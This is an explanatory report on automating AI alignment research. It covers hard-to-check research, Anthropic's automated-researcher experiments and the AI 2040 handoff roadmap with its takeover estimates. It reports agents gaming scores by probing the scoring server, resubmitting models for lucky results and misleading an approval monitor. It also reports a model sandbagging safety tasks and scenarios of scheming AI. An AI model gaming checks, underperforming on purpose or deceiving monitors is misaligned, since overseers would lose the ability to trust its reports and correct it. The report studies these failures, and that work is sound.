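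Developers could train an agent on an easier task and rely on it to generalize to the harder one. For example, if they want an agent to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, they could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. But if those tests don't measure honesty well, the agent could learn to predict their results very accurately without learning to design a better test, and nobody could reliably grade its design to find out.

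Some developers, including Amodei, expect broad training on many tasks to generalize to fuzzier ones. Bowkis and colleagues reply that models' success at writing is weak evidence for this, because people can judge writing fairly well and give useful feedback on it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving recalled disagreeing with Amodei about generalization as early as 2018 or 2019. He described a Google DeepMind model that had learned to answer factual questions without making racist remarks, but readily wrote racist poems after the team trained it on poetry. Irving accepted that better models may generalize better, but thought companies were relying too much on this.

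Researchers could also use scalable oversight to break a hard task into smaller questions. This works less well when those questions also require judgement, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about Agent N+1. Breaking up the task could still help if people judge the parts better than the whole, but nobody knows how often they do in alignment research.

An overall safety assessment also has to combine the separate answers, which involves many probabilities that depend on each other. Bowkis and colleagues think existing methods don't handle this satisfactorily. For example, researchers designed debate between AI systems for claims that follow from a chain of logical steps, where people can reject the conclusion if one step is false.

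Irving described another obstacle in the 80,000 Hours interview. In experiments at OpenAI, people debated physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. A dishonest debater could win with a long, complicated argument containing a flaw that neither debater could find, even though the honest debater suspected there was one. Irving said researchers still had no good solution, and that any form of scalable oversight might run into the same problem once AI systems go beyond what people can reliably supervise.

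Bowkis and colleagues also suggest a way to reduce the evidence that people have to combine. An agent would periodically replace a large body of research with a few new studies that captured what researchers had learned from it. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone. If it succeeded, people would have much less to read and fewer connections to work out. However, accurate predictions would show only that the new studies preserved the original conclusions, including any that were wrong.

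### Responses and partial tests

Chen and colleagues cited the institute's argument when they gave their automated researchers alignment problems that were easier to check because public benchmarks could measure them. Their experiment therefore provides little evidence about the harder-to-check tasks that worry the institute most.

Irving and Pfau later helped found Sequent (called Resolution in Irving's interview), a nonprofit for alignment research announced in June 2026. It plans to automate theoretical work alongside experiments, partly because people and computers can check a proof more reliably than an argument about what an experiment means. Its founders wrote that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", but they accept that proofs about simplified systems can't guarantee the safety of real ones, and that choosing what to prove also takes judgement. They were not confident that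 automation would work in time, even if the AIs involved weren't scheming.

One reader of *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* was encouraged that models had been improving fairly smoothly, with smaller gaps between releases. Agent N would then have more in common with Agent N+1, which would help it study its successor. But AI systems that improve in small steps can still pass the point where people can supervise them. In his interview, Irving compared this to a program that learns the board game Go by playing a weak opponent. It gets good at exploiting that opponent's mistakes and then loses badly to a strong player. An agent trained by judges less capable than itself could similarly learn to exploit their mistakes.

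Another reader wondered whether different experts could each check one part of an alignment solution, such as the mathematics or the system's design, but would not "bet the world on it". These experts might catch many errors in individual parts, but someone would still have to work out whether the parts relied on the same false assumption.

Experiments so far have addressed only parts of the argument. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposed giving safety researchers faulty AI work without warning them, to see whether they noticed the flaws, but its author later concluded that the plan mostly didn't work in its original form. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a study in which machine-learning researchers have an hour to look for errors in a paper written by AI agents, with or without help from an AI auditor. *Tampered ML* (2026) sets out a test of whether language models can judge the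 consequences of changing a method in a machine-learning paper. Tests like these can show how well reviewers find errors that the organisers know about, but they can't directly measure how many errors everyone misses.

Bowkis and colleagues propose avoiding this problem by using tasks that experts can judge but other people cannot. Researchers could give the non-experts different kinds of help and compare their judgements with the experts'. In another proposed experiment, one team would use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team would try to find them with an agent's help. The institute also suggests testing whether agents combine probabilities correctly, using sets of related events whose outcomes are known.

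### Why more research may not justify more confidence

If the institute is right, a company could produce alignment research much faster without gaining a better reason to trust its next model. In the earlier illustration, the three arguments relied on an assumption with a 0.05 probability of being false. If AI agents produced seven more arguments that relied on the same assumption, the probability that all ten were wrong would still be about 0.05, but a company that treated the arguments as independent would estimate it at one in ten billion.

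Even a company without competitors could believe a false assessment after its agents had finished every planned study, because a shared error can remain hidden unless someone looks for it. The extra time would help if the company used it for better checks. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the alignment methods that work may be slower and more expensive than the ones that don't, and that companies in a race would find them hard to adopt.

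The company would also gain more from a different kind of evidence than from more of the same kind. Suppose it found an argument that did not rely on the shared assumption, was independent of the others, and had a 0.1 probability of being wrong. The probability that every argument was wrong would then fall from about 0.05 to 0.005. Adding more arguments based on the original assumption could not reduce it that far, however many the company added.

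## Anthropic's experiments with automated alignment researchers

The UK institute's *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns mainly about research that people can't easily check. Anthropic began with easily checked alignment problems, where results receive a numerical score. In two experiments published in April and August 2026, its researchers let teams of AI agents propose methods, test them and learn from the results. The agents outscored human researchers in both experiments, though neither comparison was on equal terms.

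### Supervising a strong model with a weak one

The first experiment, reported by Wen, Qiu and colleagues in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used the problem that OpenAI's Superalignment team had studied in 2023: how to train a strong model when its only supervisor is a weaker one. It also used the same measure, the share of the performance gap recovered, on which a perfect score is 1.

The models were small enough that a training run took less than two hours. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. On this kind of task, OpenAI's strong models had usually recovered only about 10 percent of the gap.

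Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, the best of which recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days. Each agent had its own workspace for writing code and training models, and they shared a forum and a store of code. They did not have the correct answers to the test questions, but they could send their predictions to a server that returned a score. After 800 combined hours, they had recovered 0.97 of the gap. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

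One of the agents' better methods, which scored 0.93, searched the strong model's internal activity for a pattern that seemed to track which answer was right. It then gave the most weight in training to examples where this pattern agreed with the weak model's label. The researchers could still understand the agents' methods, and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have.

The agents did best with a little guidance. When each started from a different but vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools, they tried a wider range of ideas and made faster progress. Without such suggestions they soon settled on similar ideas, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the human researchers, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). A fixed workflow made them do worse because it stopped them from running a quick test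 before committing to a long experiment.

The agents worked for about 800 hours in total, while two researchers working eight hours a day for seven days would put in 112. At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid human researchers in its second experiment, those 112 hours would cost $16,800 before computing costs, so the agents were not much cheaper. The researchers also tuned existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The result shows that a company can get a much better answer in less than a week by running agents in parallel, but it doesn't show how well people would have done with 800 hours.

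### Transfer and attempts to game the score

The agents could submit as many predictions as they liked, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test. As a better check, the researchers applied two of the methods to judging answers to mathematics problems and judging computer code, changing only the settings. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, about twice the human baseline. The other recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made results worse in coding, where it relied on the strong model's judgments, which were often wrong.

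The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using Anthropic's own training system. It improved the score by half a point, which could have been chance. Anthropic described this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, so the best method may still be untested at that scale. They suspect the method didn't work because they asked the strong model for its opinions too crudely. But the agents' methods also tended to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents had worked with.

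The agents also tried to get high scores without solving the problem. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and ignored the weak supervisor. In coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some agents trained many models that differed only by chance and kept the one that scored best.

Agents even extracted correct answers from the scoring server by submitting the same predictions twice with one answer changed and seeing which version scored higher. The researchers had not foreseen any of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed about ten for hundreds of hours of work. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught, and concluded that others should test agents' methods on data the agents have never been able to query.

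### Ten alignment failures

Chen and colleagues applied that lesson in their August study. Agents had to submit a trained model instead of a list of predictions, and they never saw the test questions. The researchers also kept one benchmark for each problem completely hidden from the agents.

The agents, now built on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten alignment failures, one at a time. Four other agents first surveyed the published research on the failure. Five research agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating the same loop:

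1. The agent reads the survey and the other agents' results, searches for more papers, and chooses a method.
2. It writes a short paper describing the method before it has any results, so that it can't change its explanation to fit them.
3. A monitor, also built on Opus 4.8, reads the code and rejects any method that uses test data or copies the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The agent trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
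5. A separate program scores the model and posts the result where all five agents can see it.

For each failure, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five public benchmarks at once. The researchers calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score each method closed on each benchmark. They then combined the results with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closed 80, 80 and 10 percent of the gap on three benchmarks would score 40 percent, compared with 57 percent under an ordinary average. A method that made no progress on one benchmark would score zero.

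In the first version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen and colleagues reported these scores for the best methods:

| Alignment failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
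| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that someone has disguised | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
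| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives up the truth to agree with the user | 26% |

### How far the improvements carried over

On the hidden benchmarks, the top method for each failure beat the untrained model. Chen and colleagues then chose one of the leading methods for each failure and tested it with Petri, a tool in which one AI system invents situations to provoke bad behaviour and scores the response. The trained models did better on almost every failure. The methods also kept their benefit on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as those the agents had worked with. The larger models had at most about 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), so this was a limited test of scale.

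Higher benchmark scores did not always mean better behaviour in Petri. For deception and prompt injection, the researchers tested methods from different points in the agents' rankings. Petri scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, compared with 5.4 for a mid-ranked method and 5.7 for the top-ranked one. On prompt injection, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1 respectively. Moving from the middle of the ranking to the top therefore brought little or no further improvement in Petri. The researchers could not tell whether this was because the benchmarks had stopped being informative or because the small models had reached their limit.

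Using several benchmarks was important. When the researchers gave agents only one benchmark for prompt injection, the best method closed 71 percent of the gap on it. The same method closed 2 percent of the gap on a second prompt injection benchmark and did worse than the untrained model on a third.

The agents could also raise their scores by making a model less helpful. In a larger trial, twelve agents spent a week trying to fix ten failures at once in a 32-billion-parameter model. The highest-scoring submission reached 48 on a combined scale, but the researchers rejected it because the model refused too many harmless requests. Of the 73 rejected submissions, 69 had this problem. The agents did find ways to make the model safer that didn't depend on extra refusals, but the best submission the researchers accepted scored 22.

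Safety training can also damage a model's other abilities, so the researchers rejected methods that clearly reduced scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. The weakest of these checks was the one for following instructions, where scores fell for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The researchers tested each model on only 200 prompts, so they could reliably detect only falls larger than about 11 to 13 points. Anthropic announced that the methods had worked without degrading capabilities, but these results don't support so strong a claim.

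### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety. Each person had written a paper on at least one of the failures and was given up to eight hours to propose a training method. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

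The agents had a large advantage because they could experiment. People trained no models themselves. They submitted written proposals, which the researchers implemented without letting them see the results and revise. An agent whose first method failed could find out why and try again. The five agents also worked for 6.4 hours each, or 32 hours in total, not counting the literature survey. They could have trained about 60 models in that time if every training run took the full half-hour.

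The size of the agents' lead also depends on which figures are compared. On deception, Anthropic's agents closed 85 percent of the gap on average over several runs, while six human proposals closed an average of 20 percent. But the best human proposal did much better than that average, and the agents' best method outperformed it by only 20 percent. The agents' figure for each failure is also the highest of about 150 scores, so it is partly luck. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved on the untrained model and passed the capability checks. On the other four, the agents took longer to get ahead, 8.6 hours on average.

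A fair test of research ability would give people the same chips and the same chance to revise their ideas. Anthropic's researchers might do better than those in the study because they have more resources and stronger incentives. Chen and colleagues accept most of this and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. They think it supports a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

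The main argument for using agents this way is their low cost. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. The 32 agent-hours would therefore cost about $128, excluding the price of the chips, compared with up to $1,200 for one human proposal. Even if an experienced researcher with the same equipment could find better methods, a company could afford to have agents try far more of them.

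### Whether the agents needed human ideas

The researchers also ran 30 teams of agents with a human idea to start from and 30 without, and both groups did about equally well. In a further test on jailbreaks, they gave each of the five agents in a team a different human idea. The agents tried a wider range of methods at first, but after about 20 attempts they had settled on similar ones, and their results were no better.

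This seems to conflict with the April experiment, in which different starting points helped a great deal. One possible explanation is that all the August agents began with a survey of published research, so they already had plenty of human ideas. Chen and colleagues point out that their test therefore doesn't show whether human ideas help. It shows only that agents with access to the literature did not benefit from a person choosing their starting point.

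The agents' proposals depended heavily on that literature. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach based on earlier published work. On deception, the best human idea and the best agent idea both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as without it. The agent's version added pairs of examples that differed only in whether a statement in the prompt was true, so that the model learned to correct false statements without contradicting everything it read. The agents were good at refining known approaches by repeated testing, but the study gives less reason to think that they could replace the research that produced those approaches.

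### Aligning a more capable model

Plans for automated alignment research usually have each generation of AI systems help align a more capable one. In most of the August study, a strong Claude model instead trained much weaker ones. In a final trial, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix the ten failures in an early version of Opus 4.8. Opus was slightly more capable, scoring 158 to Sonnet's 156 on an index that combines many tests. The early version had received some initial alignment training, but not most of what Anthropic normally gives its models.

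Sonnet could create training data but not change the training method. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples made from simple templates and public data, and it closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72 percent for the released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. Anthropic calculated that Sonnet's solution was about 15,000 times as efficient as its usual procedure.

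That figure is easy to misread, because the usual procedure has to do much more than fix ten failures. Sonnet also worked directly on improving the Petri score that the researchers then reported, whereas the main experiments used Petri as an independent test. The researchers did not check whether the improvements would last through further training on other tasks. The trial does show that a model with a score to work towards can find useful alignment data for a slightly more capable model. It is weaker evidence about larger steps in capability, or about failures that the score does not measure.

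### Cheating in the second experiment

After each run, an Opus 4.8 monitor searched the agents' actions and written reasoning for cheating. It found 39 cases among 1,601 methods, or 2.4 percent. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight an agent tried to mislead the monitor that approved methods in advance. Some cases fit more than one category. Only one ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted, a lucky resubmission of a method that already worked well, and none became a reported result.

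The rate is low partly because of the stricter rules, so it doesn't show that Opus 4.8 was more honest than the model used in April. It also includes only the cheating that the monitor found, and the monitor was the same model as the agents. Anthropic was cautiously optimistic that it had caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tended to reveal its intentions in its reasoning. Chen and colleagues added that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. A model more determined to get a high score might tamper with the tests or select only its best runs, and the same monitoring might miss this.

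### What changed in the paper, and what the results support

Chen and colleagues later changed the title from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* to *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They also narrowed several other claims, though the main results stayed the same. They had first described the methods as preserving general capability, but changed this to "largely preserving", and they added to the summary that the human researchers proposed "one-shot" methods.

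They also revised their explanation of why this work was comparatively safe to automate. They first wrote that fixes were assessed by an objective benchmark, "not a fallible human". They now write that fixes are assessed by benchmarks chosen in advance rather than by open-ended human judgement. This is more accurate because people still chose the benchmarks and could have chosen wrongly.

The new title fits the evidence better. Chen and colleagues selected failures that already had public benchmarks, and kept only benchmarks on which the untrained model had clear room to improve. Wen and colleagues also wanted a problem with a clear score, and Anthropic called the one they chose "unusually well-suited to automation". Both experiments automated much of the empirical research after people had done the conceptual work of deciding what to measure. They offer little evidence about failures that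 are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, or about tasks that are hard to supervise because people may not notice a wrong answer.

Neither experiment gives a progress multiplier for alignment research. To calculate one, the researchers would need to know how long people would take to reach the agents' results, but in both cases they stopped the human work long before it matched those results. They also didn't give the agents a comparable capabilities problem, so the results can't show which kind of research AI speeds up more.

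Chen and colleagues give a reason why alignment research might fall behind. Their agents could learn quickly because each training run took half an hour. But some failures may appear only after an AI system has worked on a task for days, and researchers may need many such runs to see them. In 48 hours, five agents could run 480 half-hour experiments but only five two-day ones. Chen and colleagues expect alignment research to continue under these conditions, but perhaps more slowly than capabilities research, which gets feedback more easily. They suggest training a model to predict which experiments will work, so that agents can skip the least promising ones.

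Wen and colleagues think the limiting factor in alignment research is shifting from finding and trying methods to designing good tests. Anthropic hopes better weak-to-strong methods would also help here, because developers could use them to train agents to judge work that has no clear score. The methods found in April are not yet good enough for that, since they had mixed results in coding and failed to improve Sonnet 4.

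### Other measurements and a proposed benchmark

Agents do less well when they have to interpret their own experiments. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten AI agents on 20 interpretability tasks. The agents used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. For each task, an agent had to search about 131,000 features for the one that best matched a concept, such as the Portuguese language. It wrote test sentences, saw which features responded, and chose one.

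The best agent, built on the Chinese model Kimi K3, scored 66 overall, against 86 for reference features that experts had selected. The agents came close to the experts at finding features that responded to the right texts and not to similar ones, with a top score of 93 against 99. They were much worse at finding features that changed what the model wrote when researchers strengthened them, with a top score of 31 against 58. The agents often designed sensible tests and then misread the results.

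A reviewer of this work might see a well-chosen test and trust the wrong conclusion. But the agents ranked in nearly the same order as their underlying models did on a general index of ability. This fits Cotton-Barratt's expectation that AI systems will get better at empirical alignment research as their general abilities improve, without special effort.

Safety researchers have few measurements like these. In a November 2026 LessWrong post, *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul argued that this shortage puts safety research at a disadvantage. AI companies automate capabilities research by training models on tasks with measurable results. They can use several benchmarks of AI research ability and buy suitable tasks from some data companies. For safety research, frmsaul knew of at least two small data companies and a few benchmarks for particular skills, including *SAEScientist-Bench*.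 AISafetyResearchBench is the suggested name for a large, general benchmark that nobody has yet built.

Such a benchmark could help researchers decide which tasks to delegate to which model. It might also lead companies to compete for the top score in safety research. That could directly improve the relative rate, because companies tend to train their models on whatever they measure. The benchmark might also help capabilities research, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did, but frmsaul thinks the effect would be small compared with the money and talent already devoted to capabilities.

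In the August study, agents that worked towards a single measure of prompt injection learned to do well on that measure and little else. Companies competing on one benchmark of safety research could similarly produce models that are good at its tasks but not much better at alignment research. frmsaul also accepts that people would still have to decide which measures are worth improving, and that some problems are hard to turn into scores, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. Automating the measurable tasks would give people more time for these.

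Another proposed use is detecting sandbagging. According to frmsaul, OpenAI caught its model GPT-6 Astra deliberately underperforming on safety research tasks. Transformer, a publication about AI, reported that Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, was "very worried" that this was happening. OpenAI had written in its technical account of the model that it would probably be unable to catch a covert attempt.

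If a model can do this, its score on a safety task may understate its ability. Researchers might become suspicious if the model did much worse on safety tasks than on capabilities tasks of similar difficulty. They would have more trouble catching a model that sandbags as selectively as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*, because it could score well on a broad benchmark and still sabotage the research that matters most.

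## The handoff plan in AI 2040

A company that uses AI systems for alignment research eventually has to decide how far to trust them with that work. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, OpenBrain drifts into relying on systems it cannot check. The group's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, comes with a plan for making the decision deliberately. The decision is the handoff, after which AI systems do virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors, manage outside threats and make the strategic choices.

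The main story of AI 2040 recommends Plan A, an international deal to slow AI down. The handoff plan is in a supplement, the alignment roadmap, by Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, two of the scenario's six authors. They consider what a careful company should do without such a deal, a situation they call Plan C.

### Plans A to D

Greenblatt (2025) had already used these letters in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* to sort futures by how much political will there is to reduce misalignment risk. Plan A needs the most. In Plan D, only a small team inside the company works on the problem, with limited compute, and in Plan E almost nobody does. Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E. He argued for concentrating on Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies have the most influence.

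*AI 2040* turns the plans into choices the United States faces in 2029. Under Plan A, the United States agrees with China on a slowdown that each side can verify. Under Plan B, it sabotages China's AI projects and uses the longer lead for safety. Under Plan C, the leading company spends some of its lead on safety, and a variant called C+ adds domestic regulation. Under Plan D, companies race at almost full speed and devote at least 1 percent of their resources to safety. Plan S halts frontier AI progress for at least a few years.

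*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports the scenario authors' estimates from a comparison of the plans on the scenario's site. Eli Lifland estimated the outcomes, assuming that someone attempts each plan from early 2029. The last column gives the range of five authors' odds that each plan actually happens. "Takeoff" is the time from AI that can automate coding to AI that could take over the world.

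| Plan | Takeoff | Chance of avoiding takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future | Odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: burn the lead | 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race | 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

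All five authors think Plan D is the most likely. Lifland has little confidence in the exact figures but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than B, C or D.

Takeoff lasts about five weeks longer under Plan C than under Plan D, yet Lifland puts the chance of avoiding takeover 15 percentage points higher under Plan C. The extra weeks can't plausibly explain the whole difference. A company willing to give up some of its lead would probably also put more compute and better people into safety, and so make more safety progress each month.

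The two people behind the roadmap disagree widely about how well Plan C would work. Hamamoto reports that Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance of a misaligned takeover under the plan at roughly 70 percent, while Greenblatt puts it at about 20 percent.

### The four phases of the roadmap

Greenblatt and Larsen assume that a responsible company leads its competitors by 1 to 12 months. Its leaders would make large sacrifices to reduce the risk of takeover, including slowing down for several months. But they lean towards going ahead, and would accept a large risk of takeover to improve their chances of winning.

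The first phase, preparation, has already begun. AI systems are still too weak to threaten humanity directly or to transform safety research. The phase ends when AI more than triples the speed of labour in AI research, or when it can do virtually all of a fairly senior research engineer's job as it was in early 2025.

In the second phase, scheming becomes a serious concern because the systems could do real damage. They are also very useful, so the company monitors and restricts them while trying to get as much safety work out of them as possible. The systems run alignment experiments, study deliberately misaligned models and build tests for later use. The company trains them to reason better about questions whose answers are hard to check.

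Some of the AI labour in this phase goes into buying time. For example, AI systems could develop technology for verifying international agreements or produce demonstrations that persuade governments to take the risks seriously. If this works, the company gets a longer pause later, or the world moves from Plan C to Plan A or B.

In the third phase, the pause, the company stops raising general capabilities and uses most of its lead to prepare its best systems for handoff. It keeps some of the lead in reserve because those systems will need time to work safely once they are in charge. Greenblatt and Larsen would lengthen the pause if there were signs of scheming and shorten it if competitors were catching up quickly.

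The fourth phase starts with the handoff, which moves the problem of keeping alignment research in pace with capabilities research from people to AI systems without solving it. People at the company no longer need an overall strategy, but the AI systems do, because the competitors are still there. If the AI systems' alignment method takes little extra time and compute, they can give it to the competitors, who will have little reason to refuse it. If it takes a lot, competitors in a hurry won't use it, and a leader that does may lose its lead. The AI systems would then have to outpace the other projects, persuade governments to restrain them, or sabotage them.

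### An estimate of the relative rate

The roadmap includes one of the few published guesses at how much AI will speed up safety research. It covers the period in which AI raises the speed of labour in capabilities research from 3 times to 15 times the human pace. Over that period, the guess is that AI speeds up safety research about threefold on average. One version of the estimate uses a simple rule:

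safety speed-up = (capabilities speed-up)^0.6

The rule gives these results:

| Speed-up in capabilities research | Speed-up in safety research | Safety speed-up as a share of the other |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.9 | 64% |
| 15 | 5.1 | 34% |
| 100 | 15.8 | 16% |

If the rule is right, safety research keeps getting faster but falls further behind capabilities research with every advance. The last row may understate the lag, because the roadmap predicts a slightly larger one beyond a speed-up of 15. By then, the company would find it harder to get good work from its systems and to keep them under control.

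No one has measured the exponent of 0.6. It is a judgement that reflects the view that safety research is harder to check. The figures cover only labour, which Greenblatt and Larsen expect to help safety research more than capabilities research, so the gap in actual progress could be narrower than the table suggests.

### Why the company would pause at the handoff threshold

By default, the company pauses when its AI systems become capable enough for handoff, whether or not they are aligned enough. Greenblatt and Larsen call this level of capability Min-H. Once the company had aligned a Min-H system and filled any narrow gaps in its skills, the system could automate AI research and the accompanying technical safety work.

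The main reason for waiting until then is that a month of pause yields more safety work when the AI systems are better at it. Under the rule above, a company that can pause for five months gets about 10 months' worth of safety labour at the old human pace if it stops when AI has made capabilities labour 3 times as fast, and about 25 months' worth if it stops at 15 times. Waiting would also let researchers study systems more like the ones they are worried about.

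Above the threshold, AI 2040 expects further gains in capability to add less to safety work. People would still have to understand the research well enough to confirm that it was right, so the systems would still have to wait for them. The company would take on the danger of smarter AI without getting much more safety work done.

This reasoning assumes that the company can keep its systems under control on the way to the threshold, which the roadmap leaves mostly unstated. Greenblatt and Larsen expect monitoring and restrictions to work up to some level (which they call Max-C) above Min-H, but they aren't sure. If they are wrong, the company could lose control before the pause begins.

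The threshold also depends on how soon AI systems become good at conceptual research, which handoff requires. If they are slow to learn it, they will be extremely good at nearly everything else by the time the company reaches Min-H. Larsen's 80 percent range for the research speed-up at Min-H is 5 to 100 times. Under the same rule, the five-month pause would yield 13 to 79 months of safety labour. At the high end, however, capabilities research would also be a hundred times as fast whenever the company was not pausing, and so would research at a competitor with similar systems.

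### Stopping earlier or later

Greenblatt and Larsen would consider stopping earlier if their control methods could not handle systems at Min-H. Even then, they think a company short of time should probably accept some risk of losing control early on to save its lead for preparing the handoff. A company with an unusually long lead could pause once on the way to the threshold and again when it gets there, but they consider such a lead unlikely under Plan C.

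Poor security can also be a reason to go slowly from the start. If Chinese developers make progress mainly by stealing American models and methods, an American slowdown also slows them, and the American company loses little by slowing down. It could match the speed at which China would advance on its own, and there might never be a distinct pause.

The company might go past the threshold if it still had work to do before the handoff and had a method it was confident would prevent scheming at higher capability levels. It might also do so if smarter systems could produce more safety research without people slowing them down, though AI 2040 calls this unlikely. In a Plan D company, whose leaders keep scaling up regardless, the safety team may have no choice but to use the more capable systems that result.

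A company could also decide against handoff. One alternative is to emulate human brains on computers so that human minds could work at AI speed. The roadmap suggests, with very low confidence, that this might take three to five years of massive effort with powerful AI, which makes it almost hopeless in Plan C. Another alternative is for the leading company to stop advancing its AI, let competitors overtake it, and put all its resources into safety research that those competitors could use. Greenblatt and Larsen think chief executives would be strongly against this. They add that competitors might not apply the research properly, but warn that a company could use this argument as an excuse to keep advancing.

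### When handoff would be safe

Nobody can prepare an AI system for every problem that its successors will face. In his essay *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Greenblatt therefore argues that the first system people defer to must be aligned, wise and competent enough to make its successors more aligned, wiser and more competent than itself. He describes systems that meet this standard as being in a "Basin of Good Deference", where later systems would improve even if the first one were slightly flawed.

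Small differences in whether each generation of AI reduces or worsens the faults it inherits would compound. Hypothetically, if each generation removed half of the faults, about a thousandth of them would remain after ten generations, whereas if each made the faults 20% worse, they would be about six times as bad. The initial system might look much the same to its developers in either case.

An aligned system would also need to be competent, because it could otherwise misjudge a competitor, waste the remaining lead, or trust a flawed argument about how to align its successor. A competent but misaligned system would be worse, like Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, which was very good at making its successor serve Agent-4's goals.

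Greenblatt and Larsen are unsure exactly what an aligned system should want. Their best guess is that it should be corrigible, meaning it generally follows human instructions given through the proper channel, such as a political institution, and never tries to undermine people's ability to oversee or change it.

To get there, the company would first have to rule out scheming, because a scheming system can pass any test it recognises. It would then build tests of how the system behaves and what it can do. Finally, it would train the system on some of those tests and hold out others, to check whether the system also improved on tasks it had not trained on. If the first two steps succeed, the third is a fairly ordinary machine-learning problem.

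Hard-to-check research is again the main difficulty. The proposed tests resemble Carlsmith's. An AI system could try to rediscover unpublished work on AI safety theory. It could receive only what people knew in 2005 and propose strategies for experts to judge with hindsight. It could also design a rocket without any trial launches, and engineers could then build it to see if it flew. The authors hope that AI systems will learn general habits of good reasoning from such tasks and apply them to alignment. They accept that such training is itself capabilities research and could speed up the whole process.

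Ruling out scheming is harder because the company may have no confirmed schemers to study. It could experiment on models it has trained to behave like schemers, but what it learns may not apply to real ones. It could also rely on methods that should work in principle. The roadmap describes readable reasoning, like Safer-1's in *AI 2027*, as the most promising of these, as long as the system stays capable enough to be useful.

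These methods could fail in a way the company notices, or work too slowly to finish within the lead. They could also fail while appearing to work, which is the danger the UK AI Security Institute described. The roadmap's only remedy for an unnoticed failure is to have two lines of defence, preventing scheming and control, so that one might hold if the other fails.

### The authors' own warnings

Greenblatt and Larsen describe the roadmap as a very rough draft, more like internal research notes than a finished product, and write that misaligned AI takeover is "arguably the most likely outcome" of following it. The plan makes the best use of limited time and resources, but they don't think these are enough for a high degree of safety. That pessimism fits Larsen's estimate of 70 percent better than Greenblatt's 20 percent.

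Greenblatt and Larsen expect real companies to act much less sensibly. Companies will probably raise capabilities too fast and go straight past the roadmap's thresholds for stopping. They will also be slow to hand off formally, because people want to stay involved. As the AI systems speed up, the staff will no longer be able to follow the work, and the systems will be running the research without anyone having decided that they should. Greenblatt and Larsen think this would be riskier than a planned handoff, for which the company would at least have measured the systems' abilities and compared the alternatives.

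Clear evidence of danger might not change this. The roadmap advises a company that catches its AI scheming to tell the public, keep records that outsiders can check, and use the incident to argue for Plan A. But it also advises preparing for companies to catch misbehaviour repeatedly and keep using the systems anyway.

In the Plan C chapter, as Hamamoto summarises it, the leading American company grudgingly pauses just before full automation, and its competitors catch up. The companies then assure the president that they can give a fifth of their compute to safety and stay well ahead of China. Development resumes, and *AI 2040* refers readers to the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* for what follows. *AI 2040* calls Plan C better than Plan D "but still a bad plan", because a few months would be too little for safety teams that are small, rushed and too optimistic about their own work.

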